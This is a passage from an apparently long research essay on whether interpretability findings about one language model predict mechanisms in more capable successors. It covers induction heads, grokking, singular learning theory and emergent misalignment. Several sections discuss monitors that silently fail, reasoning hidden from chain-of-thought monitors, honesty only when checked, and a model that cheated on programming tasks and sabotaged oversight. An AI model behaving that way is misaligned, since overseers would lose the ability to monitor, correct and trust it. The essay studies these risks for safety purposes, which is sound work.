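Some claims about the tested model would still hold for a successor that used the same algorithm with different heads and connections. For example, the bracket-counting circuit fails on very long lists because it averages, not because of the particular neurons that do the averaging. This is presumably why ordinary dense models failed in the same way.

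Numerical predictions are less likely to carry over to a larger model. The list length at which the mechanism fails depends on the model's threshold and on how precisely it computes the average, and both can change while the algorithm stays the same. We might therefore be able to use an explanation of the smaller model to predict what kind of input will cause errors in the larger one, but not how often those errors will occur. We need to know the error rate to judge whether the larger model meets a standard like 99.9%.

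Safeguards that depend on particular components are the least likely to carry over to a new model. In Pythia, some attention heads stopped performing their functions during training and others took over, with no visible effect on performance. If a monitor read one of the old heads to check what the model was about to do, it would report nothing unusual, and ordinary tests wouldn't reveal that it had stopped working. Developers would have to find the right component again in every successor, and perhaps several times during training.

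There is also the question of how much confidence a run of successes can provide. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough answer. If something has happened in all *n* cases so far, and we had no idea beforehand how likely it was, the probability that it happens next time is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If an algorithm has turned up in all five models examined, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that it will turn up in the next one. To reach 99.9%, it would have to turn up in 998 models in a row. The rule also assumes that the next model is like the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it is more capable than all of them.

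A reason to expect mechanisms to recur in larger models would be more useful than a long list of cases. Trott suggests looking for mechanisms whose function is closely tied to what training rewards. Keeping track of earlier tokens is an obvious way to predict the next one, so almost any good language model is likely to learn it, whatever its size. This argument is convincing for basic machinery but much weaker for a disposition such as honesty with overseers, because a model can often get the same reward whether it is honest by habit or only when someone might check. Extending the argument to dispositions would require a theory of what training produces, as well as a catalogue of circuits.

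Developers may also disturb the pattern themselves by acting on what they find. Steel discusses interventions that change the system whose behavior they relied on, such as an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The project allowed two rice harvests a year, which made it worthwhile for landowners to rent machines. This ended the arrangements between rich and poor villagers that had made the original situation predictable. Similarly, a company might find an unwanted mechanism in one model and change the next model's training to remove it. The successor might lose the mechanism or learn another way to get the same result, and either way the old explanation would be out of date.

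Finally, a mechanism can recur in a more capable model without explaining the model's new abilities. Sheng and Fu also used reinforcement learning to improve their networks at proofs that combine several rules. In the networks that improved most, the circuits for these proofs had the largest share of components not found in the circuits for the individual rules. When the researchers disabled those extra components in a sparse network, it applied single rules about as well as before but got worse at combining them. A researcher who had explained only the single-rule circuits would have found them working as expected and missed the components that the harder proofs depended on.

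## Whether greater capability brings new mechanisms

A successor could keep every mechanism of a tested model and still have new ones, like the extra components that Sheng and Fu found in their improved networks. The no-new-mechanism premise is that none of these additions matters to the claim. Researchers have watched at least one important mechanism form in language models that previously lacked it, so we can ask how useful a complete explanation of the earlier model would have been.

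### How induction heads form

Language models predict the later parts of a text better than the earlier parts, because they have more to go on. This is called in-context learning, since the model picks up patterns from the text in front of it while its weights stay the same. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that much of this ability may come from a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a model is reading the opening of *Harry Potter*, where it processes the name "Dursleys" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The name has already appeared once, and the model has just read "urs" for the second time. The circuit works like this:

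1. The first head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the "leys" in the first mention carries a record that "urs" came before it.
2. The second head, called the induction head, searches for a token whose record matches the current token. It finds the first "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even if they never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested for induction heads by showing models a random sequence twice. They classed a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and made that token more likely to be predicted next.

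"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token of a text and its loss at the 500th. Early in training, this difference was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose abruptly to about 0.4, meaning the extra context made the correct token about one and a half times as probable. It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in models of many sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, which is perhaps 1–2% of training for a large model.

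Models with a single layer never formed induction heads and never gained much in-context learning. The explanation predicts this, because the induction head needs the output of the first head, and in a one-layer model all the heads run side by side. To test the explanation further, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head finds tokens by comparing what it is looking for with a "key" that each token provides. The researchers let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

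smeared key at position *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1

Each head learns its own value of *s*, a number between 0 and 1, during training. A smeared key makes the first head unnecessary, so a single layer should be enough. One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

This is strong evidence for small models. In those made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared when Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads. They didn't run that test on their largest models, and for some of these they had only 15 snapshots of training. They also suggest that models may first learn to combine layers during this window, which would make induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once. That would weaken the premise further, because more mechanisms would be new.

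### What an account of the earlier model would have left out

A complete explanation of a two-layer model after 2 billion training tokens would not have included induction heads, because none had formed yet. The explanation would have been correct, but it would have led to wrong predictions about the same model 3 billion tokens later, even though only the amount of training had changed.

They would also have missed a new kind of mistake. The opening of *Harry Potter* refers to Mrs Dursley twice before it mentions Mrs Potter. Induction heads improved the models on average, but here they made the models wrongly expect "Dursley" to follow "Mrs" again, and so get worse at predicting "Potter".

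The one-layer models illustrate the same point about size. Heads in a one-layer model can't build on each other's output, so a complete explanation of the model can't include a circuit that depends on heads doing so.

A good enough researcher might have predicted the circuit from the architecture alone. Olsson and colleagues correctly predicted what smeared keys would do, but they had already found induction heads in trained two-layer models. To predict a mechanism that nobody has seen, researchers need to know what training will produce as well as what the architecture allows.

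Induction heads are an example of an important mechanism that was absent at one point in training and present soon afterwards. They do not themselves weaken claims about the next language model, because they form so early that any model worth testing already has them.

In-context learning can also change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. Olsson and colleagues note that it makes behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate, and that some meaningful learning or optimisation might eventually happen while a model is running. Over a week of work, a model could build up a procedure in its activations that never appeared in a short test.

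### Smooth loss and sudden skills

The formation of induction heads is unusually easy to see because it produces a small bump in the total loss curve. Barez and colleagues warn that most transitions are too small to show up there, so a smooth curve is no evidence that nothing new has formed.

There may be a great many such transitions. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a model learns divides into separate skills and facts, or "quanta", each of which the model either has or lacks. Some quanta help with more tokens than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. The model also assumes that their usefulness follows a power law:

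share of tokens that the *k*th quantum helps with ∝ *k*^−(1 + α)

If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens it helps with, then a model that has learned the first *n* quanta has

avoidable loss ∝ *n*^−α

where avoidable loss is the part that further learning could remove. This is a smooth curve of the same shape as the ones researchers measure when they enlarge real language models. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083.

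We can use that exponent to work out how visible a new skill would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has learned a million quanta.

- **How often the next quantum helps.** The formula gives about one token in 40 million.
- **What it does to the loss.** It removes a fraction α/*n* of the avoidable loss, which is 0.083 divided by a million, or about one part in 12 million. Nobody could see this on a graph.
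- **What it does to the skill.** On the tokens that need it, the model goes from lacking the skill to having it fully.

Suppose developers make the model ten times larger, so that it has room for ten million quanta. The avoidable loss falls by about 17%, to 10^−0.083 of its previous value. This is a modest change on the loss curve, but the model has gained nine million quanta.

If this picture is right, the persistence premise is true, because enlarging a model adds new mechanisms and keeps the old ones. But the argument holds only if none of the new ones is relevant to the claim. Most of the nine million new quanta would surely be irrelevant, such as those that store the names of minor towns. Still, to keep the chance that any of them matters below one in a thousand, the average chance per quantum would have to be below about one in nine billion, if the chances are independent. That may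 well be true for a narrow claim, but it would be hard to justify for a claim about sabotage without knowing what the new quanta are.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this picture on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. They trained a small network to compute whether three particular bits out of 100 added up to an odd number. Each subtask used a different three bits, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average loss fell smoothly.

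The pattern was less clear in language models. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens draws on many quanta, although they admit that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation. They also tried to find the quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping tokens that would change its weights in similar ways. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result fits the theory but tests it only weakly.

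Later results on the quantisation model are mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it accurately predicts how loss falls as models get larger, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Barez and colleagues describe a newer method that groups training examples by how their loss changes over time. It finds concepts that models learned abruptly at identifiable moments, with no matching change in the total loss. The premise is in doubt as long as improvements in average loss can hide new skills, even if the quantisation model isn't exactly right.

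Michaud and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers could forecast when a model will learn a skill if they could estimate how often that skill would help to predict the training text. For example, if a model needs to see 1,000 useful examples, it would need about 40 billion tokens to learn a skill that helps with one token in 40 million. But researchers have to think of the skill first, and the calculation covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a skill for its results, however rarely it helps to predict text.

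### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, which they called emergent. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these abilities seemed to appear suddenly only because of how researchers had scored the models.

Suppose a question has a ten-token answer, and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it will answer about one question in a thousand correctly. At 80% per token it answers 11% correctly, at 90% it answers 35%, and at 98% it answers 82%. Accuracy per token could improve steadily from one model to the next while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The score would suggest that a new ability had appeared, even if the same mechanism had only become more reliable.

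Barez and colleagues conclude that this explains some but not all of the reported cases. Researchers have since found sharp transitions in measures that can change gradually, including the loss on individual examples and the internal representations formed during a single training run. One example is the growth of in-context learning, which is measured as a difference between two losses, with no all-or-nothing credit. It is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

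The dispute is mostly about whether abilities appear suddenly, whereas the premise is about whether anything new appears. A mechanism could develop slowly over ten generations of models and still be missing from the one that researchers explained. A score could also jump without any new mechanism. If Schaeffer and colleagues had been right about every case, abilities would be easier to forecast, but even then the premise could be false.

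An all-or-nothing score isn't always misleading, either. If an attack on a computer network has ten steps, it succeeds only if all ten do, so steady improvement in each step would matter to the defenders mainly when the whole attack started to work. In that case the combination premise would have failed, because the explanation would have listed the right mechanisms without predicting what they could achieve together.

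### Reports about internal states

Some recent examples are closer to what safety researchers worry about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether language models can report on their own activations. Researchers recorded the pattern of activations produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations while the model was doing something else. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported one immediately and connected it with shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer.

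Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time under the best conditions. They were the most capable of the nine models in the study and generally did best, which suggests that the ability grows with capability. But the trends were complicated. Some older models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests, so part of the difference may be willingness to answer. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and that its mechanisms might be shallow.

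*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for those mechanisms in open models and found a two-stage circuit. A set of "gate" features makes the model answer "no" by default. When researchers inject a concept, features in earlier layers respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, so the model answers "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these suppress the same gates.

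The circuit was absent after pretraining. At that stage, Google's Gemma 3 reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability to detect injected thoughts appears, the researchers used OLMo, whose developers publish snapshots from each stage of training. The ability was still missing after fine-tuning on examples of good answers. It appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. OLMo then reported an injected thought about 10 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

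Further experiments suggest that training the model to compare better and worse answers created its circuit for detecting disturbances in its own activations. The ability didn't appear when the researchers shuffled which answer counted as better. It still appeared when they removed any one subject from the training data, and training on any single subject produced it to some extent.

This is a clear counterexample to the premise when the training recipe changes, because a full account of OLMo before DPO would not have included the circuit. It is weaker evidence about capability, since the circuit came from the new training stage and the model stayed the same size.

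In the same work, researchers left Gemma 3's weights unchanged but suppressed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Ordinary tests had greatly understated an ability the model already had. An explanation of the finished model could have included the circuit, but someone who looked only at the circuit's usual effect on behaviour might have dismissed it as unimportant.

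### Reasoning without written steps

Current models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can check this text for signs of trouble, but only if the important reasoning appears there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could undermine this check: solving problems without written steps and controlling what the written steps contain.

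OpenAI found that the first ability, reasoning without writing anything down, improves as a model's perplexity after pretraining falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI also found that some changes of architecture improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve the second ability. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

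In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity reliably leads to more unwritten reasoning. The post also mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing each token and so can do more reasoning without writing it out.

Developers can improve this ability without aiming for it. They lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at almost everything, including unwritten reasoning. The ability also seems to grow fairly smoothly, so developers can anticipate it. But an ability can improve because an old mechanism gets more accurate or because a new one forms, and we can't tell which from the perplexity. Researchers who had explained how a weaker model did two steps of silent arithmetic wouldn't know whether its successor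 did ten steps by the same method.

### Half-formed mechanisms

A defender of the premise can reply that new mechanisms may grow gradually from small beginnings. A sufficiently complete explanation of the earlier model would then include those beginnings, even if they hardly affected its behaviour.

The best evidence for this comes from a phenomenon called grokking. A small network trained on clock arithmetic soon memorises the answers to every training example, but it does no better than chance on new sums. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on new sums suddenly rises. Judging by its answers, the network made no progress on the rule for most of that time and then learned all of it almost at once.

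In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network adds numbers using trigonometric identities, like the Clock algorithm described earlier. This let them define progress measures, which are numbers calculated from the network's internals that change continuously as a mechanism forms. For example, a researcher who knows which parts of the activations the finished circuit uses can take an earlier snapshot of the network, delete the other parts, and measure how well it performs.

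Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit grew throughout the long plateau. Accuracy on new sums rose only when the circuit was complete and the network got rid of its memorised answers. Someone with the right measure could have tracked the ability as it developed, before any behavioural test detected it.

Researchers have also made successful predictions about grokking. In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed that a network shifts from a memorising circuit to a general one because the general circuit can produce the same answers with smaller weights, which training favours. They used this theory to predict two effects, then confirmed both. A network that has learned the rule can go back to memorising if it is trained further on too few examples, and a network trained on an intermediate number of examples may learn the rule only partly.

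Language models, too, sometimes form internal mechanisms before their performance improves. Barez and colleagues describe a model that developed attention heads for tracking grammatical structure before its scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those heads delayed the improvement. In another case, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was at a plateau, and that knowledge then improved rapidly.

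Even the sudden appearance of induction heads may be more gradual than it looks. In controlled experiments in 2024, Singh and colleagues found that many heads slowly acquired induction-like behaviour, and that their largely additive contributions together produced the sharp improvement. A researcher who looked at one head at a time would have seen no sudden change, but would have had plenty of time to notice many heads changing in the same direction.

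This is a good reply to the idea that dangerous abilities will always arrive without warning, but it only partly defends the premise. The explanation would have to include mechanisms that barely affect the model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders are most likely to miss features that are rare or that contribute little to the activations. Researchers would also need to recognise what a half-formed mechanism would become. During the plateau in grokking, the general circuit is a faint pattern in a network that mostly memorises, and we can easily recognise it only because we know the finished algorithm.

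The examples above all compare snapshots from a single training run, but an earlier snapshot of a model is different from a smaller model. If developers train a successor from scratch, its mechanisms will develop during its own training, and the old model may never have contained early versions of them. For example, a normal one-layer transformer shows no sign of an approaching jump in in-context learning, however long it trains.

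Grokking experiments also differ from ordinary language-model training. The networks train repeatedly on a small dataset, often with a strong penalty on large weights. Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that the quantitative results transfer to large-scale pretraining.

### Warnings found in hindsight

A more general problem is that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually study a mechanism after it has finished forming, use what they learn to choose a measure, and then apply it to snapshots saved earlier in training. The same is true of attempts to detect transitions with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. So researchers have shown that warning signs existed, but not that anyone would have recognized them at the time.

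Studies done in hindsight also provide little evidence about false alarms. They start with mechanisms that became important and look for early signs of them, so they leave out half-formed structures that looked just as likely to become important but faded or turned out to be harmless. Suppose a model contains 1,000 growing structures, one of which will become dangerous, and a warning system catches 90% of dangerous structures but also flags 5% of harmless ones. It would probably flag the dangerous structure, along with about 50 harmless ones. A hundred successful studies in hindsight could confirm the 90% rate without providing any evidence about the 5% rate, and developers would need both to decide how to respond to an alarm.

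To get both, researchers would have to state in advance which structures they expected to become important and when, then finish training and count the misses as well as the successes. They have done something like this for memorisation, by forecasting whether a model will be able to recite a particular passage from its training data. This is an easy target because they can name the passage beforehand and check the answer exactly. Barez and colleagues consider forecasts of broader changes in capability, including those relevant to safety, underdeveloped. Researchers also fine-tune small models to forecast when an ability will emerge, but this method doesn't depend on understanding the mechanism.

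Biderman and colleagues report that snapshots from partway through a model's training are better predictors of what it will finally memorise than smaller models whose training is complete. If other abilities follow the same pattern, the best evidence about a new mechanism in a more capable successor will come from the successor's own training, and nobody will have that evidence when deciding whether to start the training.

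## Whether a theory of training could cover models not yet built

Before developers train a model, they know the training recipe but not what mechanisms the model will have, which depend on that recipe and some random numbers. A good enough theory of how recipes produce mechanisms could let researchers work out which mechanisms to expect in a model that doesn't exist yet. They could then make claims about that model without relying on the persistence and no-new-mechanism premises, which assume that it will resemble older models.

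### Predicting, intervening and designing

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) argues that researchers should study the training process as well as the trained model, because an account of training can apply to any model that the training produces.

The paper's title refers to film directors' habit of leaving problems to be fixed in post-production. The paper argues that AI companies do the same. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before.

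Biderman and colleagues suggest judging progress by three abilities:

- **Predicting.** Researchers forecast a property of the model before training ends, and ideally before it starts.
- **Intervening.** They notice during training that the model is developing badly, and redirect it.
- **Designing.** They choose a property in advance and construct a recipe that reliably produces it.

Researchers only need to know what training will produce to predict a model's properties. They also need to know how a change to training would alter the result, including its side effects, if they want to intervene. Designing a model requires them to work backwards from a desired property to a way of training that reliably produces it, and no choice of data or architecture will guarantee a property that depends on the random seed.

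Designing a model to have a chosen property is difficult even when the property is easy to count. Suppose a developer wants the share of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match official statistics. Using the same shares in the training pictures doesn't achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. Making a model honest with its overseers is much harder, because nobody can count honesty in the training data.

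Developers can also acquire these abilities without understanding why training works. They might make predictions by fitting a curve to past models, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands. Biderman and colleagues therefore treat the abilities as signs of progress toward the goal of a theory that explains why training produces what it does.

### Learning mechanics

A large group of theorists believes such a theory is on its way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They point to simplified networks with exact solutions, useful limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings, and regularities that recur across very different systems.

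One reason for their optimism is that nothing about training is hidden. In its simplest form, each step follows the rule

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

where η is the learning rate and the gradient lists how the loss responds to each weight. Researchers can record every number involved. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect one another, and nobody has a simple description of the data.

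A very small case shows what a theory of this kind can do. Take a network with two layers, each consisting of a single weight, that has to learn a pattern of strength *s*. Its output depends on the product of the two weights, *u*. If the weights start out small and equal, the rule above gives approximately

rate of change of *u* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

At first *u* is tiny, so it hardly grows. Then it rises quickly and levels off at *s*. Starting from *u* = 0.001, the network takes about 3.5 units of time to get halfway to a pattern of strength 1, and about 23 units for a pattern of strength 0.1. With only one layer, the growth rate becomes *s* − *u*. The slow start disappears, and the network gets halfway to either pattern in about 0.7 units.

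Anyone can repeat the calculation with a different pattern strength, different starting weights or a different number of layers, since all three are parts of the recipe. Theorists have similar results for larger networks without ReLUs. Barez and colleagues give these results as one possible explanation for why learning in real networks alternates between slow and fast periods, but they say nobody has fully established the connection for realistic transformers.

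Biderman and colleagues reject the objection that training is too complicated and random to have a useful theory. They point out that thermodynamics and genetics successfully use statistics to study random processes. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to predict averages. Simon and colleagues aim mostly at coarse averages, and prefer accurate predictions of the typical case to strict bounds on the worst case. They list foundations for AI safety among their goals, but a theory that predicted average behaviour perfectly could still miss rare sabotage. Simon and colleagues expect to need interpretability as well, and compare it to biology and their own subject to physics.

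### The local learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability is closer to the questions that safety researchers ask, because it studies how a model's internal structure forms during training. Its main mathematical tool is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings compute the same function.

The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Take a trained network and consider all nearby settings of its weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

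volume ∝ ε^λ

A few simple cases show what λ measures:

- With one weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ = 1/2.
- With *d* weights that the data determine completely, λ = *d*/2.
- If the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, one can increase while the other decreases, so together they count as one weight and λ = 1/2.
- With a loss of *w*⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and λ = 1/4.

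*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares a model to a machine. Mechanistic interpretability provides the wiring diagram, and λ measures how far the parts can move without changing what the machine does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that λ does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the weights, and that researchers define it at local minima because they rarely know the best possible weights.

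The coefficient is relevant to prediction because it affects which solution the theory favours. For a learner that follows the rules of Bayesian probability and has seen *n* examples, the favoured solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

*n* × (loss per example) + λ × ln *n*

Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is 50 higher. After 10,000 examples, the lower loss counts for 100 in the complicated solution's favor and the higher λ counts for about 460 against it, so the theory predicts the simple solution. After 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and about 576, so the theory predicts the complicated one. Someone who knew both solutions could predict this switch, which comes at about 55,000 examples.

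Researchers don't usually know the solutions in advance, and developers train networks by gradient descent, which needn't follow the Bayesian rule. But researchers can estimate λ at different points in training. According to Barez and colleagues, the estimates for transformers change at recognisable stages in the formation of internal structure. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) mentions refined versions of the coefficient that researchers have used to follow attention heads as they specialise.

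So far researchers have matched these changes to known events only afterwards. Checking them is also harder in large models, because researchers have no independent account of the mechanisms to compare with λ. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show what the new structure does, since a model could become more complex by learning chess openings or by learning to recognise when someone is watching.

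*Patterning* (2026) takes a step towards design. It treats λ as a target and uses measurements of how a model's structure responds to its data to influence which of several equally accurate algorithms the model learns. This would be very useful in cases like the Clock and the Pizza, where two algorithms get every answer right but have different weaknesses. But developers would first have to know which algorithms are available.

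### Forecasting what a model will memorise

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) imagined an engineer who wants to know, without paying for the whole training run, whether a large model will recite sensitive passages from its training data.

"Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" tried to predict which passages the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorise, using either smaller finished Pythia models or earlier snapshots of the large one. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order. A passage counted as memorised if a model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

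In the table, precision is the share of predicted passages that the large model memorised, and recall is the share of its memorised passages that the forecast identified. The number of parameters and training tokens determines how much compute each forecast requires.

| Basis of the forecast | Share of full training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 96% | 20% |
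| Finished model, 1.4 billion | 12% | 93% | 55% |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion | 58% | 88% | 80% |
| Early snapshot of the large model | 16% | 92% | 50% |
| Middle snapshot | 58% | 91% | 71% |
| Late snapshot | 86% | 94% | 92% |

The engineer cares most about recall, because each missed passage could be a leak. A forecast based on a model about a ninth of the size misses almost half of the passages the large model memorises. Even with 86% of the training done, the forecast misses about one in twelve. Precision is high throughout, so it is much easier to predict that the model will memorise a passage than that it won't. Most safety claims are of the harder kind, predicting that a model won't do something.

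Snapshots also do poorly for the compute they use. At 58% of the full training compute, the smaller finished model identified more of the memorised sequences than the snapshot did. The later summary by Biderman, Khan and colleagues, that snapshots predict memorisation better than smaller finished models, therefore seems too favourable to snapshots. An early draft of the 2023 paper reported much higher recall for snapshots because of an error in the analysis code.

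The engineer might try placing sensitive passages early in the data, so that a test partway through training would cover them. The 2023 paper suggested this because earlier work had found that a passage's position made no difference. More recent studies with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise passages they see later in training. Moving the passages would therefore also change how likely the model was to memorise them. Other work suggests that models absorb passages most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, and nobody yet has a theory that combines these effects.

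These forecasts compare what models recite without using their mechanisms, so a mechanistic theory might do better. But what a model will recite is about as simple as a prediction target can be, and predicting it is still an open problem.

### Warning signs of misalignment

Fine-tuning is easier to study than pretraining because it starts from a known model and takes much less time. Researchers would also like to predict one of its surprising side effects, called emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad answers in one narrow subject may start behaving badly in general. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

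Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations and found which features became more active after the bad training. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see whether it began to misbehave. Ten features had the strongest effect, and the most influential of these normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

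They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the imitation, because a malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. If so, the new behaviour comes from a mechanism that was already in the original model, and someone who had explained that model could have known about the mechanism.

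The feature separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared in their tests at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for computer code. The feature was substantially more active even at 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0%. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

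This warning comes before visible misbehaviour but not before training, because the researchers had to fine-tune each model to measure the change. They also point out that their task was fairly easy, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and brief fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged. Longer training might require other tools.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen on risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded the original model's activations as it read each of several hundred test questions, then used these to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions, which reduces the typical error by 11–29% compared with guessing the average every time.

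Zhang and colleagues fitted their predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and tested it on others. They could therefore predict which questions would get bad answers from a model they had already fine-tuned and partly tested, but they did not predict whether a new dataset would make a model misaligned. They also observe that the original model can't be the whole explanation, because different datasets affected different questions.

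Another result from Zhang and colleagues comes closer to explaining how the damage spreads. When a test question's activations in the original model were similar to those for the training questions, fine-tuning tended to change both sets of activations in similar ways. At a middle layer, this initial similarity explained about 84% of the variation in how closely the changes matched, whereas similarity to random directions explained about 3%. At the last layer, the initial similarity explained only 26%. They tested this on a single family of models, and they measured changes in activations, which don't always change behaviour.

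*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) turns a related idea into a theorem. The expected change in a model's alignment score depends on how far the training data lie along the direction that separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, weighted by how strongly learning one thing affects another in that model. Researchers can therefore put in a different dataset or starting model and get a different prediction. The theorem assumes that these effects of learning one thing on another stay roughly stable during fine-tuning. That assumption has support for short training runs but would be a bold one for a whole new model.

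### Changing what training teaches

Some researchers already use such tools to intervene. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examine preference data before anyone trains on it. Each prompt in this data has a better and a worse answer, and they use sparse autoencoder features to find concepts more common in the better answers, including concepts nobody meant to reward. In Dolci, a popular open dataset, they found signs that training would weaken a model's safeguards, and models trained on it did become easier to trick into breaking their rules.

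Their reasoning starts from a formula for the ideal result of this kind of training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

β controls how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and differ only in that one flatters the user. If flattery accidentally adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, training makes the flattering answer about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the other. A developer who knows this can subtract 0.2 from the reward of flattering answers.

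Bhalla and colleagues tested this idea by rewriting answers for 5% of prompts so that a model would learn an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence. They then tried to prevent the model from learning the trait by adjusting the reward, filtering the data, changing the model's activations during training, or adding a prompt that asked for the trait. All four reduced the trait to some extent, though filtering individual tokens worked less reliably for traits that affect a whole answer. The formula assumes that training reaches the ideal result and that the rewarded concepts are independent, but real training may satisfy neither.

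Developers can also intervene much earlier, by leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that filtered material related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to teach it to them through further training. In later work, filtering individual tokens became more effective as models were scaled up over a roughly 100-fold range.

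Filtering training data comes closer than anything else in this area to justifying a claim that a model not yet built will lack something. The reasoning is simple, since a model can't reproduce text it was never trained on. But a more capable model might work out the missing knowledge from what remains, or find it with a search tool. Filtering can also have side effects. In one study, deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise other people's. A filter might also miss some biases. In another study, a model picked up a hidden bias from a second model's output, which consisted only of numbers. Sabotage requires little specialised knowledge, so it is also unclear what a developer would filter out to prevent it.

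Barez and colleagues outline a system in which developers choose a quantity to monitor, set an acceptable range in advance, adjust training when the quantity leaves that range, and check that the problem doesn't return. The researchers know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

### Building the explanation in

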